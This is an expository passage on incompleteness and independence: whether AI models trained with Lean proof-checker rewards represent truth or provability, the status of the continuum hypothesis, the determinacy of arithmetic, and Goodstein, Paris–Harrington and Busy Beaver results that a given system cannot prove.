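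Other solutions to the paradoxes can give a different result. In *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* (2018), Johannes Stern develops a theory of truth and provability in which Penrose's general strategy yields a sound argument, but judges the argument implausible because it depends on a pathological feature of the theory. *Proving that the mind is not a machine* (2018) also finds that an argument against mechanism works under one particular solution. A mechanist can answer either argument by rejecting the theory of truth behind it, so neither establishes as a mathematical fact that the mind is not a machine.

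In *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, Corradini and Galvan (2024) showed that if some system derives exactly the arithmetical sentences that people can prove, then there is a determinate non-arithmetical sentence that people can prove and the system does not derive. They add that a difference between mind and machine need not favour the mind, since a machine might derive arithmetical sentences that no person could prove.

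### A limit on proving is not a limit on meaning

No one has ruled out that some formal system derives exactly what people can prove about numbers. Even if one does, people could still sensibly ask whether Goldbach's conjecture might be true though nobody could ever prove it. That question would make no sense if "true" meant "humanly provable". The unsolvability claim is that there are truths nobody could ever prove. So a limit on what people can prove does not show that they mean "provable" when they say "true".

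The *parity argument* applies the same standard to models as to people. Someone might argue that because a model can earn checker reward only for what Lean's theory derives, its state about a sentence must represent only derivability in that theory. By the same inference, if F derives exactly what people can prove, then people would mean only "derivable in F" by "true". If the inference fails for people, it is not valid for models either.

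How mathematicians treat independence is also evidence of what they mean when they assert a conjecture. A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA would lead them to conclude that the conjecture is true. If they meant that PA derives it, they would have to conclude that it is false. The same argument applies to any system that people can name and have reason to trust, but not to a hidden system that derives exactly what people can prove. Proving any sentence independent of that system would prove the system consistent, which people could never do. For such a system, the evidence has to come from what people can intelligibly ask and suppose, which is less direct.

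Mechanism is easier to defend for models than for people, because a model is certainly a program. The sentences a model would ever present as settled therefore correspond to some formal system, though it may be an inconsistent one, since models make mistakes. That system need not be Lean's theory. Gödel's theorems do not prevent a model from presenting the consistency of Lean's theory as settled because it learned it from a textbook.

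The conclusion of the parity argument is that Gödel's theorems alone do not decide whether models represent truth or provability. The argument does not show that any model represents truth, and it does not challenge the content premise, which is that a state represents whatever explains its success. That premise could still support the provability reading for models, even though a limit on proving does not.

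#### Is human provability a definite notion?

Koellner doubts whether the idealised mind makes enough sense for the debate to have an answer. He calls the idealisation already unjustified when the axioms assume that the mind knows every truth of pure logic. Cheng reports that Koellner concludes, at the end of his second paper, that the no-machine and unsolvability claims are either indefinite or about as good examples of absolutely undecidable statements as we might find. Timothy Williamson argues that idealisation has no principled stopping point, so any mathematical truth is provable in principle. If so, the unsolvability claim is false and the no-machine claim follows from the disjunction, but only because "humanly provable" now covers far more than living mathematicians could prove.

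The parity argument does not need the idealisation. Actual people will write only finitely many proofs, so a formal system with all their conclusions as axioms derives everything they ever prove. It would be absurd to infer that people mean "derivable in that system" by "true". A defender of the provability reading can fairly reply that this system played no part in how anyone learned mathematics, whereas Lean's theory helps to explain why a model's proofs earned rewards. But this reply appeals to how people and models learn, and no longer to a limit on what they can prove.

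#### Does learning to count make the difference?

People learn number words by counting things and using the results. A child who counts 17 stones, then 18 more, and then the whole pile can find out that 17 + 18 is 35 without any proof. If she gets the sum wrong, her answer will not match the count. Someone who thinks that people mean truth, rather than provability, when they make claims about arithmetic can say that this practice connects their words to numbers, and that a model that learned arithmetic only from a proof checker's rewards has no such connection.

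Under this reply, meaning still depends on more than the ability to prove things, but the comparison between people and models is limited. The reply is strongest against a model that has encountered arithmetic only through Lean's checker, whereas actual models also learn from large amounts of ordinary text in which people count, measure and calculate.

Counting does not fully explain how people come to mean the ordinary numbers either. Nobody has counted to 10¹⁰⁰, and a structure with extra elements beyond all the standard numbers agrees with the ordinary numbers on every count that anyone could finish, though it can differ on claims about every number, such as "PA is consistent". To mean the ordinary numbers, a person has to understand that each of them can be reached from 0 in finitely many steps, and counting alone does not demonstrate this. A defender of the provability reading needs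 a reason to think that an AI model could not acquire this understanding in the same way people do.

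## Sets and numbers: which unprovable statements have an answer (1963 to today)

People can describe the natural numbers as those that lie finitely many steps from 0. Nobody has a comparable description of all the sets of real numbers, which are the subject of the continuum hypothesis, the most famous statement that ZFC leaves open. If the continuum hypothesis has no answer, there is no truth about it for a proof assistant to prove.

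### The continuum hypothesis

Two collections have the same size if their members pair off exactly, as the whole numbers and the even numbers do when each n goes with 2n. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that the whole numbers cannot be paired off with the real numbers, which include every infinite decimal. The *continuum hypothesis* (CH) is that no size lies in between, so every infinite set of real numbers pairs off with either the whole numbers or all the real numbers. Set theorists write ℵ₁ for the smallest size above that of the whole numbers and ℵ₂ for the next one up, so CH means that there are ℵ₁ real numbers. Hilbert put CH first on his 1900 list of problems.

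Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC cannot refute CH, provided ZFC is consistent. He built a universe of sets, L, in stages, adding at each stage only the sets that a formula can define from those already there. All of ZFC's axioms hold in L. Every real number in L appears at a countable stage, meaning one with no more stages before it than there are whole numbers. There are ℵ₁ countable stages and each contains only countably many sets, so L has ℵ₁ real numbers and CH holds there.

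Paul Cohen completed the result in 1963 by showing that ZFC cannot prove CH either. His method, *forcing*, starts from a universe M and adds new sets to it. To add real numbers, he treated each one as an infinite row of 0s and 1s and built a table with ℵ₂ rows. A *condition* fills in finitely many cells of the table. The finished table meets every requirement expressible in M that can always be met by filling in more cells. For example, rows 5 and 9 must differ, because any condition leaves a column empty in both rows, where one can get a 0 and the other a 1. So all the rows differ, and by similar reasoning none of them belongs to M. The new universe contains M, the table and the sets they generate, and it also satisfies ZFC's axioms. It has at least ℵ₂ real numbers, so CH fails as long as the new sets don't include a pairing that shrinks the old ℵ₁ or ℵ₂. They don't, because any uncountable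 collection of Cohen's conditions includes two that agree on every cell they both fill in.

Forcing can also make CH true. Each condition is a countable piece of a list that assigns real numbers to ℵ₁ places. The construction adds no new real numbers, and the finished list contains all of them.

Gödel hoped to settle the continuum hypothesis (CH) with new axioms, and he proposed *large-cardinal axioms*, which assert the existence of sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. These axioms have answered many questions about sets of real numbers that a formula can define, but Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay found that they do not settle CH. The forcing that changes CH uses a collection of conditions much smaller than the large cardinal, so it leaves the cardinal's special properties intact. A universe with the cardinal can therefore be extended to one that keeps the cardinal and satisfies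 CH, or to one that keeps it and violates CH. Koellner remarks in *The Continuum Hypothesis*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that Gödel chose as his test case precisely the point where his programme fails. Lean's theory has roughly the strength of ZFC with some inaccessible cardinals, so if that set theory is consistent, Lean does not decide CH either.

*A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (Han and van Doorn, 2020) gives a complete proof in Lean 3, an earlier version of Lean, that ZFC does not decide the continuum hypothesis (CH). The result was then one of the last six open items on a well-known list of a hundred theorems to formalise. Han and van Doorn defined formulas and formal proofs as Lean types and wrote out the axioms of ZFC as formulas. They then built universes that assign each statement a value in an algebra, ranging from "false" at the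 bottom to "true" at the top. ZFC's axioms all get the top value, and so does anything derived from them. CH gets the bottom value in one universe and the top value in another, so ZFC can neither prove nor disprove it. The half of the proof in which CH comes out true was much harder, and their set-theory library grew from 2,723 lines of code to 7,020. Gödel and Cohen had to assume that ZFC is consistent, but Han and van Doorn did not, because Lean's type universes supply enough sets to construct structures satisfying ZFC.

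### How CH differs from a Gödel sentence

Trusting ZFC gives a reason to accept its Gödel sentence, which is true if ZFC is consistent, but no reason to accept or reject the continuum hypothesis. If ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when either the hypothesis or its negation is added.

CH also makes no difference to arithmetic. Every structure that satisfies ZFC contains its own version of L, which satisfies CH and has the same whole numbers. If ZFC plus CH proves an arithmetical sentence, that sentence holds in this L and therefore in the original structure. Since this works for every structure satisfying ZFC, ZFC proves the sentence without CH. Forcing gives the same result for the negation of CH, since a forcing extension also keeps the same whole numbers. Adding CH or its negation to a ZFC-based checker therefore gives an AI model no new arithmetical theorems to prove, whereas adding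 a consistency statement does.

So CH cannot support the gap premise the way a Gödel sentence does. The independence proof shows that a system can neither prove nor refute CH, but a further argument is needed to show that CH has a truth value.

### Feferman's doubt

Solomon Feferman, whose theorem on reflection showed how much arithmetic can be proved by repeatedly adding axioms, thought there was no such truth. In a mailing-list post, *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?* (1997), he called CH "inherently vague" and traced this belief to a "gut feeling" based on history and philosophy. The history is the long failure to settle CH, together with Levy and Solovay's result. The philosophical worry is that CH concerns every set of real numbers, including sets that no formula defines, and Feferman thought that nobody could make this notion of an arbitrary set precise. He had no such doubts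 about the whole numbers.

He later proposed a way to test the idea. His approach uses theories that assume the law "p or not p" only for statements about a definite totality, such as the whole numbers, and otherwise follow intuitionistic logic, which does not assume it. A statement counts as definite relative to such a theory if the theory proves "p or not p" for it. Feferman conjectured that one such theory, T, does not prove "CH or not CH", and Rathjen (2014) proved the conjecture in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories*.

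The theorem makes Feferman's position precise, but it is unlikely to change anyone's mind. T does not include the assumption that the collection of all sets of real numbers is a definite totality. Someone who thinks it is will add that assumption to T and derive "CH or not CH" immediately. Rathjen's proof does not settle whether the assumption is correct, which is what the two sides disagree about.

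### Hamkins's many universes

Joel David Hamkins reaches a similar verdict by accepting more sets instead of fewer. *The set-theoretic multiverse* (Hamkins 2011) argues that there are many universes of sets, including forcing extensions, each as real as the others, whereas the usual view is that there is only one, in which CH is either true or false. Hamkins compares people who deny that forcing extensions exist to those who once denied that −1 has a square root, and draws a parallel with non-Euclidean geometry, which mathematicians first treated as a curiosity inside Euclidean space. On his view CH is already settled. Set theorists can make it true or false by moving to a larger universe, and their detailed knowledge of how to do so is the answer.

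Hamkins also predicts that set theorists will never settle CH as they once hoped to, by finding a new axiom that everyone considers obvious and proving that it implies or refutes CH. He thinks that once they saw the implication, they would stop finding the axiom obvious, because they are so familiar with universes where it fails.

His best example is an axiom that Chris Freiling proposed in 1986. Suppose a function f assigns to each real number x a countable set f(x) of real numbers, and two darts thrown at the number line land on x and y. Since f(x) is countable, y is almost certainly not in it, and by symmetry x is almost certainly not in f(y). Freiling's axiom is only the weaker claim that for each f, at least one such pair exists. But if CH is true, the real numbers can be put in an order with only countably many before each one. If f(x) consists of x and everything before it, then for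 any x and y, either y is in f(x) or x is in f(y), so no such pair exists. Freiling's axiom is in fact equivalent to the negation of CH. Mathematicians did not accept it as a refutation of CH, and many replied that they distrusted the dart argument because of their experience with sets that have no well-defined length or area.

This record is suggestive, but knowing structures where a statement fails is not enough to show that the statement has no answer. Logicians know models of PA in which the statement "PA is consistent" is false, yet hardly any of them conclude that the consistency of PA is a matter of choice. Hamkins also needs the claim that universes where CH holds and universes where it fails are equally legitimate.

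Admitting every structure that satisfies ZFC also creates a problem. If a statement is true only when it holds in all of them, then "ZFC is consistent" is neither true nor false, since it fails in some. But such structures exist only if ZFC is consistent. Pluralists can avoid this problem by admitting only universes connected by forcing, which all share the same whole numbers. The American set theorist W. Hugh Woodin raised an objection to this narrower view. If certain large cardinals exist and the unproved Ω conjecture holds, the view implies that a broad class of truths about the whole universe of sets can be computed from the truths about a limited part of it. Set theorists generally expect the universe to be too rich for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the burden is on pluralists to modify their view.

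### The case for an answer

Woodin has also looked for axioms that would settle CH. If large cardinals exist, forcing cannot change which statements are true in some smaller parts of the universe of sets, and Woodin wanted axioms that would extend this to a part large enough to express CH. Given a strong form of the Ω conjecture, such axioms exist and all of them imply that CH is false. One of them, (∗), stands out because it makes as many statements of a certain form true as possible. It implies that there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers.

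Woodin's later work favours CH. Gödel's L is too small to contain the bigger large cardinals, but Woodin found evidence for a similar, larger universe, Ultimate-L, that could contain all of them. An axiom stating that the real universe has this form would make CH true and settle practically every other question that forcing leaves open. But rival axioms have the same virtues, and at least one makes CH false. According to *The Landscape of Large Cardinals* (2022), Hamkins grants that this programme differs from earlier attempts, but he denies that any such picture could show that set theorists' experience of universes without CH was a confusion.

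Recent work by Woodin and Koellner approaches the question through uniqueness. *Beyond the reach of forcing* (Woodin 2023), a set of slides, defines a theory as categorical if all its well-founded structures have the same form. A structure is well-founded if there is no infinite sequence of its sets in which each belongs to the one before. Forcing cannot produce rivals to a structure that is unique in this sense. However, the definition takes for granted which sequences are infinite, and therefore the ordinary numbers as well.

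None of this settles whether CH has an answer. The strongest arguments on both sides depend on unproved conjectures, and one mathematician's work has supported opposite conclusions.

### Are the whole numbers any better off?

Feferman's position depends on a contrast between numbers and sets, and a well-known argument by Hilary Putnam threatens it. In *Models and Reality* (1980), Putnam asked what could fix the interpretation of a mathematical theory. If we write down everything we accept about numbers, many different structures will satisfy the list. If we add that we mean the intended structure, or that our words stand in some special relation to it, we only lengthen the list, and the longer list also has unintended interpretations.

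Such structures are easy to construct. We can take any axioms true of the ordinary numbers and add a new name c with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and the ordinary numbers satisfy any finite selection if c names a large enough number. So the full list is consistent, and by the completeness theorem some structure satisfies it. In that structure c is larger than every standard number. *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013) shows that PA has as many different countable structures of this kind as there are real numbers.

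The construction works even if we start from *all* true arithmetical sentences. The resulting structure then agrees with the ordinary numbers on every sentence, so it gives no reason to doubt that each sentence is true or false. The doubt comes from structures that satisfy everything we accept but disagree with one another on some sentences. If nothing in our use of "number" excludes any of these structures, the sentences on which they disagree would seem to have no truth value.

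#### Can computing pick out the standard numbers?

Perhaps the way people use numbers rules out non-standard structures. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no machine can compute the addition or the multiplication in a countable non-standard structure satisfying PA. Hermes and Kirst (2023), in *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*, compare several proofs of the theorem and check them by machine.

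The proof for addition uses a task that no machine can do. All programs are numbered, and the machine must answer "yes" for each program that stops with output 0 when run on its own number and "no" for each that stops with output 1. It must also answer for every other program, but there either answer is allowed. If such a machine existed, someone could write a program that takes a number, runs the machine on it, and outputs 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The machine would be wrong about that program.

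PA proves that for every k there is a number d such that the nth prime divides d exactly when n is below k and program n stops with output 0 within k steps. In a non-standard structure, let k be one of the extra elements. Every run that really stops does so within an ordinary number of steps, so d records the outcomes of all of them. If a machine could add in this structure, it could find out whether the nth prime divides d. For the prime 5, it would search for an element q and a remainder r below 5 such that q + q + q + q + q + r = d, and the search would succeed because PA proves that division with a remainder always works. The machine could then perform the impossible task, so no machine can add in the structure.

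Some philosophers have concluded that people's numbers must be the standard ones because people can add. Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten developed a view of this kind, computational structuralism, in 2005. The argument relies on Tennenbaum's theorem, which, as *Searching through the reals* (2015) notes, means that no one can computably define the non-standard operations in terms of the ordinary numbers. But a machine computes a sum if it stops after finitely many steps, and someone who doubts that we have a definite idea of the ordinary numbers will also doubt that we have a definite idea of "finitely many". Tim Button and Peter Smith argued in 2012 that the theorem doesn't help against such a doubter. Halbach and Horsten could reply that they mean actual practice with numerals, not the theoretical notion of a computable function. But actual practice, like counting, never gets far enough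 to rule out the non-standard structures. The argument works if we have a definite notion of a finite computation, but someone who has that notion can already say which numbers are standard.

#### Proving that there is only one number structure

Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that any two structures satisfying his axioms have the same form. His induction axiom covers every property of numbers, not only those that a formula expresses. The proof matches the zero of one structure with the zero of the other, and whenever two elements match, it matches their successors. The property "has a match" belongs to 0 and passes from each number to the next, so by induction every element has a match.

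The proof relies on "every property", meaning every set of numbers. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) therefore calls it shaky evidence for our belief that the structure of numbers is unique, since it appeals to the uniqueness of something much more complex. Jouko Väänänen's *internal categoricity* avoids this problem. It uses one theory with two vocabularies for numbers and an induction principle that applies to formulas mixing them. Dedekind's matching can then be carried out within the theory, without assuming anything about which sets exist outside it. The version in second-order logic also needs no set theory, and *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux* (2026) explains that it implies Dedekind's original theorem.

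Button and Sean Walsh draw a philosophical conclusion from such results in *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) and later work. Because the theory proves that all number structures match, it also proves, for each arithmetical sentence, that the sentence holds in all of them or fails in all of them. They call this *intolerance*. *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2022) reports their view that intolerance challenges the idea that arithmetic has many equally good subject matters.

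The theorem does put pressure on such a person, who can no longer state the view inside the theory. It guarantees that two speakers' uses of "number" agree if each lets the other's words into their own induction principle, but it does not show that either speaker means the ordinary numbers. Some structures satisfy the entire theory and also the false claim that PA is inconsistent. Within such a structure, the two speakers' numbers match perfectly, but both include extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers.

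The same method also applies to CH, which Feferman considers indefinite. In 2015 Väänänen and Tong Wang proved a matching result for any two versions of the set-theoretic universe that are equally tall. CH concerns only sets that appear early in the construction of any universe, so differences in height do not affect it, and the theory proves that CH holds in every version or fails in every version. Vann McGee had made a stronger claim in 1997, arguing from a related theorem that every sentence of set theory has a determinate truth value. So internal categoricity cannot be what makes arithmetic definite and leaves CH indefinite, and a reader who rejects the argument for CH as too easy should also reject it for arithmetic.

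### Doubts about arithmetic itself

Jared Warren, the conventionalist who holds that rules of use make mathematics true, and Daniel Waxman turned this doubt into a general challenge. Humans are finite and have used number words only finitely many times. Warren and Waxman ask what in this practice could settle the truth of every arithmetical sentence, including those that nobody will ever prove or refute. They argue that this is a serious difficulty for any view that accepts more than a trivial amount of determinacy, even in basic arithmetic.

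In the 1990s Hartry Field suggested that the physical world could help fix what we mean by the ordinary numbers. If time never ends and any two moments are finitely many seconds apart, then the seconds to come form a sequence exactly like the ordinary numbers, whether or not we can describe it. This would make the truth of arithmetic depend on cosmology, which few mathematicians would accept. Another idea uses a *supertask*, in which a machine tests 0 in half a minute, 1 in the next quarter-minute and so on, so that it has tested every number when the minute is up. Warren and Waxman argue that supertasks don't help explain determinacy. A sceptic can still ask whether the machine has tested exactly the ordinary numbers, which was the original question.

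Goodsell's *Arithmetic is Determinate* (2021) replies to Field and to Warren and Waxman. It uses a logic of possibility and of plural expressions such as "some things" to prove that arithmetic is determinate. The proof is meant to persuade even people who think that only finitely many things exist, since it concerns what there could be. However, the reader has to accept the logic first, and a sceptic about "finitely many" may be equally sceptical about "any things there could be".

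Hamkins extends his doubts to numbers. He points out that each universe of sets has its own whole numbers, and that their uniqueness is a theorem in each universe, yet different universes can have different ones. *The Copernican Multiverse of Sets* (2020) discusses the axioms he proposed for the multiverse, one of which, the well-founded mirage, implies that each universe's numbers look non-standard from some other universe. Victoria Gitman and Hamkins constructed a collection of universes that satisfies these axioms, so the axioms are consistent if ZFC is. But they constructed it within ordinary set theory, and its universes have numbers that are non-standard by the background theory's definition. This does not show that the numbers used outside the construction are non-standard too. Hamkins also expects that somebody will eventually find an analogue of forcing for arithmetic. Nobody had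 done so when he wrote, and for now the light switch he describes for CH has no counterpart for Goldbach's conjecture.

Hamkins and Yang (2013) prove a sharper result in *Satisfaction is not absolute*. Two universes can share the same structure of numbers and still disagree about which sentences are true in it. Hamkins and Yang conclude that believing in a definite structure of numbers does not by itself commit anyone to definite arithmetical truth. However, the universes must agree about any sentence that someone could write down, because its truth in the structure depends only on the numbers they share. They can disagree only about a "sentence" whose code is one of the extra elements, and which is therefore infinitely long. If the shared numbers are the ordinary ones, there are no such sentences, and the universes agree about every sentence.

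### What a sceptic about numbers has to give up

The doubts about arithmetic all concern the idea of "finitely many". A formal proof also has to be finite, so if "finite" has no definite meaning, neither does "has a proof in Lean's theory". The doubts fully apply to the claim that *no* proof of some statement exists, but not to a proof that a computer has accepted, since that proof can be inspected.

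This scepticism therefore does not help a defender of the provability reading. On that reading, the model's state has the content "Lean's theory derives p", which is supposed to be clear even when "p" is not. But, as with Curry's formalism, anyone who holds that claims about what a system does not derive are true or false must say the same of every Π1 sentence. Given consistency, the gap premise then follows for those sentences.

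There is more room to doubt that the twin prime conjecture has a truth value, because different structures can satisfy all the true Π1 sentences and disagree about a Π2 sentence. A formalist can therefore coherently hold that Π1 sentences have truth values and that the conjecture may not, but this position is odd. The formalist already accepts that "a search for a twin pair beyond a will end" is definite for each number a, and that "every number" is definite enough for Goldbach's conjecture. The formalist would have to explain why combining the two produces a question without an answer. Without such an explanation, it is reasonable to count the conjecture as true or false and, if it is true and Lean's theory does not derive it, as a truth that Lean misses.

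CH is the one case where the provability reading might capture everything there is to know. If Feferman or Hamkins is right, a model that represented CH only as following from some axioms and not from others would omit nothing, whereas the same treatment of Goldbach's conjecture would omit whether it is true. If Woodin's programme succeeds, CH will look more like Goldbach's conjecture, and either CH or its negation will be a truth that Lean's present axioms can't prove.

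## Concrete statements about whole numbers that a given system cannot prove (1977 to today)

The continuum hypothesis makes no difference to arithmetic. The arithmetical truths that have supported the gap premise so far, such as Gödel's G and the consistency of PA, are sentences that logicians built to study provability. A mathematician might reasonably ask whether the gap also affects questions that look like ordinary mathematics. Since 1977 logicians have found statements of this kind that PA cannot prove, but very few that are unprovable in systems as strong as ZFC or Lean's theory.

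### Goodstein's process

In 1944 the English logician Reuben Goodstein studied a process that can start from any whole number. Write the number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way, so that 11 becomes 2²⁺¹ + 2 + 1. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in powers of 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and continue, raising the base by 1 each time, until the number reaches 0.

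The run from 3 is short. Since 3 = 2 + 1, the first step gives 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. In base 3 this is a single 3, so the next step gives 4 − 1 = 3 again. In base 4 the number 3 has no 4 to replace, so each remaining step only subtracts 1, giving 2, 1 and 0.

The run from 4 begins with 2², which becomes 3³ − 1 = 26, or 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2. The next values are 41, 60, 83 and 109. The last digit falls by 1 at each step and reaches 0 in base 5. The next step borrows from the middle digit, which makes the last digit as large as the base allows. The base therefore roughly doubles each time before the last digit returns to 0, first in base 11 and then in base 23. In base 402,653,184 the leading digit drops to 0 and the middle digit becomes 402,653,183. The base roughly doubles again each time the middle digit falls by 1, so the run reaches 0 after 3 × 2⁴⁰²⁶⁵³²¹¹ − 3 steps, a number with about 121 million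 digits.

Every run ends, which can be proved by replacing the base with ω at each stage to get an ordinal. The run from 3 becomes ω + 1, ω, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the run from 4 starts with ω^ω and continues with ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 2. Raising the base does not change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that every run ends. The ordinals in the argument all lie below ε₀, the first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gerhard Gentzen had proved PA consistent in 1936 by reasoning about descending sequences below ε₀, so by the second incompleteness theorem PA cannot justify that reasoning in full. PA can justify the reasoning up to any one tower of ωs, but no single proof covers every tower, because taller towers need more complicated instances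 of induction and a proof uses only finitely many instances.

This means that if PA proves a search always ends, the search's length can grow no faster than a bound that depends on some fixed tower of ωs. The starting numbers 4, 16 and 65,536 correspond to towers of two, three and four ωs, so the lengths of Goodstein's runs eventually exceed every such bound. PA still proves, for each particular starting number, that its run ends, since that is a true Σ1 sentence. Second-order arithmetic, ZFC and Lean's theory can all carry out the whole ordinal argument.

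### A theorem about colouring

Paris and Leo Harrington published an earlier example in 1977. It modifies a theorem of Frank Ramsey, whose simplest case is that any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. In general, suppose we assign one of c colours to every group of k numbers chosen from 1 to N. If N is large enough, there are m numbers whose groups of k all have the same colour. PA proves Ramsey's theorem.

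Paris and Harrington added the condition that the chosen set must have at least as many members as its smallest member, so {3, 8, 20} qualifies but {4, 8, 20} does not. The strengthened theorem is still true. If no finite N were enough, one could combine the counterexamples for each N into a colouring of all the whole numbers that has no set of the required kind. But Ramsey's infinite theorem gives every such colouring an infinite set with a single colour, and the first few members of that set form a set of the required kind.

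Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that if the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem holds, then PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA therefore cannot prove the strengthened theorem unless PA is inconsistent. PA also proves that the theorem is equivalent to the statement "PA proves no false Σ1 sentence". This statement is a reflection principle, so trainers who added it to a PA-based checker would also make the strengthened theorem provable.

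### Friedman's search for examples beyond ZFC

Goodstein's theorem and the colouring theorem are both provable in ZFC. The American logician Harvey Friedman has spent decades looking for statements about finite objects that can be proved only with large cardinals. One of his examples concerns graphs whose points are finite sets of rational numbers. Whether a line joins two points may depend only on the order of their numbers. For instance, if a line joins {1, 3} to {2, 5}, one must also join {10, 30} to {20, 50}. Friedman's statement is that every such graph contains a certain kind of collection of points, no two of them joined by a line, that includes shifted copies of its own points. The statement also limits how complicated the fractions need to be, so a machine can check each case, which makes the statement Π1.

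According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Friedman says that even ZFC with cardinals far larger than inaccessible ones cannot prove this statement, but he has not published a proof of this. The example also differs from Goldbach's conjecture in that Friedman designed it with the large cardinals in mind, and nobody had asked about such graphs for another reason.

### Busy beavers

A less selective way to look for the gap is to examine all computer programs in order of size. In 1962 Tibor Radó proposed a suitable measure of size, the number of states in a Turing machine. Such a machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. In Radó's version the symbols are 0 and 1, and the tape starts with all 0s. A machine with n states has a table of 2n entries, each specifying what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Some machines run forever.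 BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that stops.

No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, another program could decide whether any n-state machine stops by running it for BB(n) steps and checking whether it was still going. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

The values from BB(1) to BB(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine in 1989 that stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 a largely amateur collaboration proved in Coq that no five-state machine stops after more steps, as *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes. The proof builds each machine's table only as far as the machine uses it, which reduces nearly 17 trillion possible machines to 181,385,789. To show that a machine never stops, the proof usually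 finds a set of tape configurations that contains the starting one, contains none where the machine stops, and has no step leading out of it. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, including one that settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps.

In 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this value. Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean in July 2026, and the translation was complete by 25 July, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

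For a given number m, the claim "BB(n) = m" amounts to a Π1 sentence, because a computer can check that some n-state machine stops after exactly m steps, which leaves only the claim that none stops later. A consistent system with basic arithmetic therefore never proves a wrong value, but it may fail to prove the right one.

### A machine that looks for a contradiction

If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(n) for any large enough n. *The Undecidability of BB(748)* (Riebel, 2023) explains the argument with a machine that lists every proof in ZFC and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Suppose the machine has k states and ZFC proves that BB(k) = m. ZFC can also prove, by tracing the machine's first m steps, that it has not stopped by then. Since no k-state machine stops after more than m steps, ZFC can then prove that this one never stops. That would prove that ZFC is consistent,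 which a consistent ZFC cannot do, by the second incompleteness theorem. The argument also works if m is only an upper bound, so ZFC cannot prove any upper bound on BB(k). It extends to every larger number of states, because unused states can be added to the machine.

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit machine of this general kind, with 7,910 states. It searched for a counterexample to Friedman's graph statement, so showing that it runs forever required an assumption about large cardinals. Stefan O'Rear soon removed that assumption by building a machine that looks directly for a contradiction, as Aaronson, in *Three announcements*, reports. Others have since made it much smaller:

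| States | Date | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 215 | October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The smallest known size is 215, which Reshetnikov reached on 21 October 2026. The record was 432 until 11 October, and people working with ChatGPT produced two of the intermediate machines. Reshetnikov used Claude to write a machine-checked proof in Rocq for his machine. The machine's table has 430 entries and would fit into about half a kilobyte.

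Part of the saving comes from leaving out axioms. BusyBeaverWiki's *Talk:Logical independence* (2025) explains that the machines search for contradictions in ZF without the axiom of regularity, which rules out sets that contain themselves. A contradiction in ZFC would imply one in this smaller system. The axiom of choice can also be left out safely, because Gödel's universe L shows that ZF and ZFC prove the same arithmetical sentences, just as it did for ZFC with and without the continuum hypothesis.

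The first Busy Beaver value that ZFC cannot derive lies in the range from BB(6) to BB(215). In *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (2020), Aaronson conjectured that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(20) and that PA cannot prove that of BB(10). In 2025, after others had shown how enormous BB(6) is, he suggested in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that independence from ZFC might begin at 7, 8 or 9 states. These are guesses. The best proven bound for PA is also 215, because the smallest machine built specifically for PA is larger, with 372 states.

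Lean's theory can prove that ZFC is consistent and therefore that Reshetnikov's machine never stops, so that machine does not show a limit on what Lean can prove. In February 2026 Matthew House built a machine with 493 states that searches for a contradiction in ZFC plus "there exist arbitrarily large subtle cardinals", a much stronger assumption than Lean's theory makes. If that system is consistent, Lean's theory cannot prove any value for BB(493).

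### Famous open problems

Nobody has shown that a famous open problem about whole numbers is independent of ZFC. Forcing cannot help, because it does not change which statements about whole numbers are true. Logicians have to show that a statement implies the consistency of the system, or that it yields a function that grows faster than any the system can prove total, and there is no sign that known open problems do either. For a Π1 problem such as Goldbach's conjecture, an independence proof would also prove the conjecture, so it would be at least as hard to find as a proof from stronger axioms.

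Turing machines can express such problems too. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 744-state machine that does the same for the Riemann hypothesis. Fifteen states are enough for Paul Erdős's conjecture that every power of 2 above 256 has a 2 among its base-3 digits. A proof of the value of BB(25) would therefore settle both Goldbach's conjecture and Erdős's. But if the value of BB(25) turns out to be independent of ZFC, the cause could be some other 25-state machine, and either conjecture might still have an ordinary proof.

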